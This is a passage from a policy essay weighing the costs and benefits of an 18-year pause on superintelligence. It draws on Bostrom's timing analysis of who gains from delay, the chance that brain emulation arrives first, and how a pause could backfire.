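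The principle counts equally against a company that builds superintelligence alone and a laboratory that secretly emulates a person to forestall it. A treaty on AI is easier to defend, since it needs wide agreement to work. But a treaty led by the United States and China would still burden billions of people whose governments had little influence over it.

Those costs would fall unevenly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to shorten the best delay. Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, they may keep postponing superintelligence forever. The American and Chinese presidents are both over 70, which is perhaps a weak safeguard against this.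 Limiting the halt to a fixed term, with a public vote on renewal, would be a better safeguard, but it would also give opponents regular chances to end the halt before emulation was ready.

### If the delay fails to change the order

A delay could be worthwhile even if superintelligence still came first. On the illustrative figures used earlier, an 18-year delay has about a one-in-four chance of letting emulation arrive first. If having emulation first would lower the risk from AI by ten percentage points, which is also an invented figure, that chance would lower the risk by about 2.5 points on average. To benefit people alive today, the delay has to lower a 30 per cent risk by 11 points. Most of the reduction would therefore have to come from other sources, such as alignment research or better international inspection.

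Bostrom suggests that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might do some good by persuading governments to fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative. But he lists many more ways a pause could backfire. If a pause came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse a later one that mattered more. Development could move into secret military programmes, or chips could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. The institutions set up to enforce the pause could also remain after they were no longer needed and make governments more authoritarian.

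A government that wanted these other benefits would probably choose a different delay. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, which starts with AGI already available, safety research cuts the risk by nearly half in the first 16 months of a pause. Extending the pause to 18 years removes only about another fifth of the original risk. Bostrom assumed these rates, and research before AGI might progress more steadily, but anyone who defends an 18-year halt on safety grounds has to justify the last 16 years.
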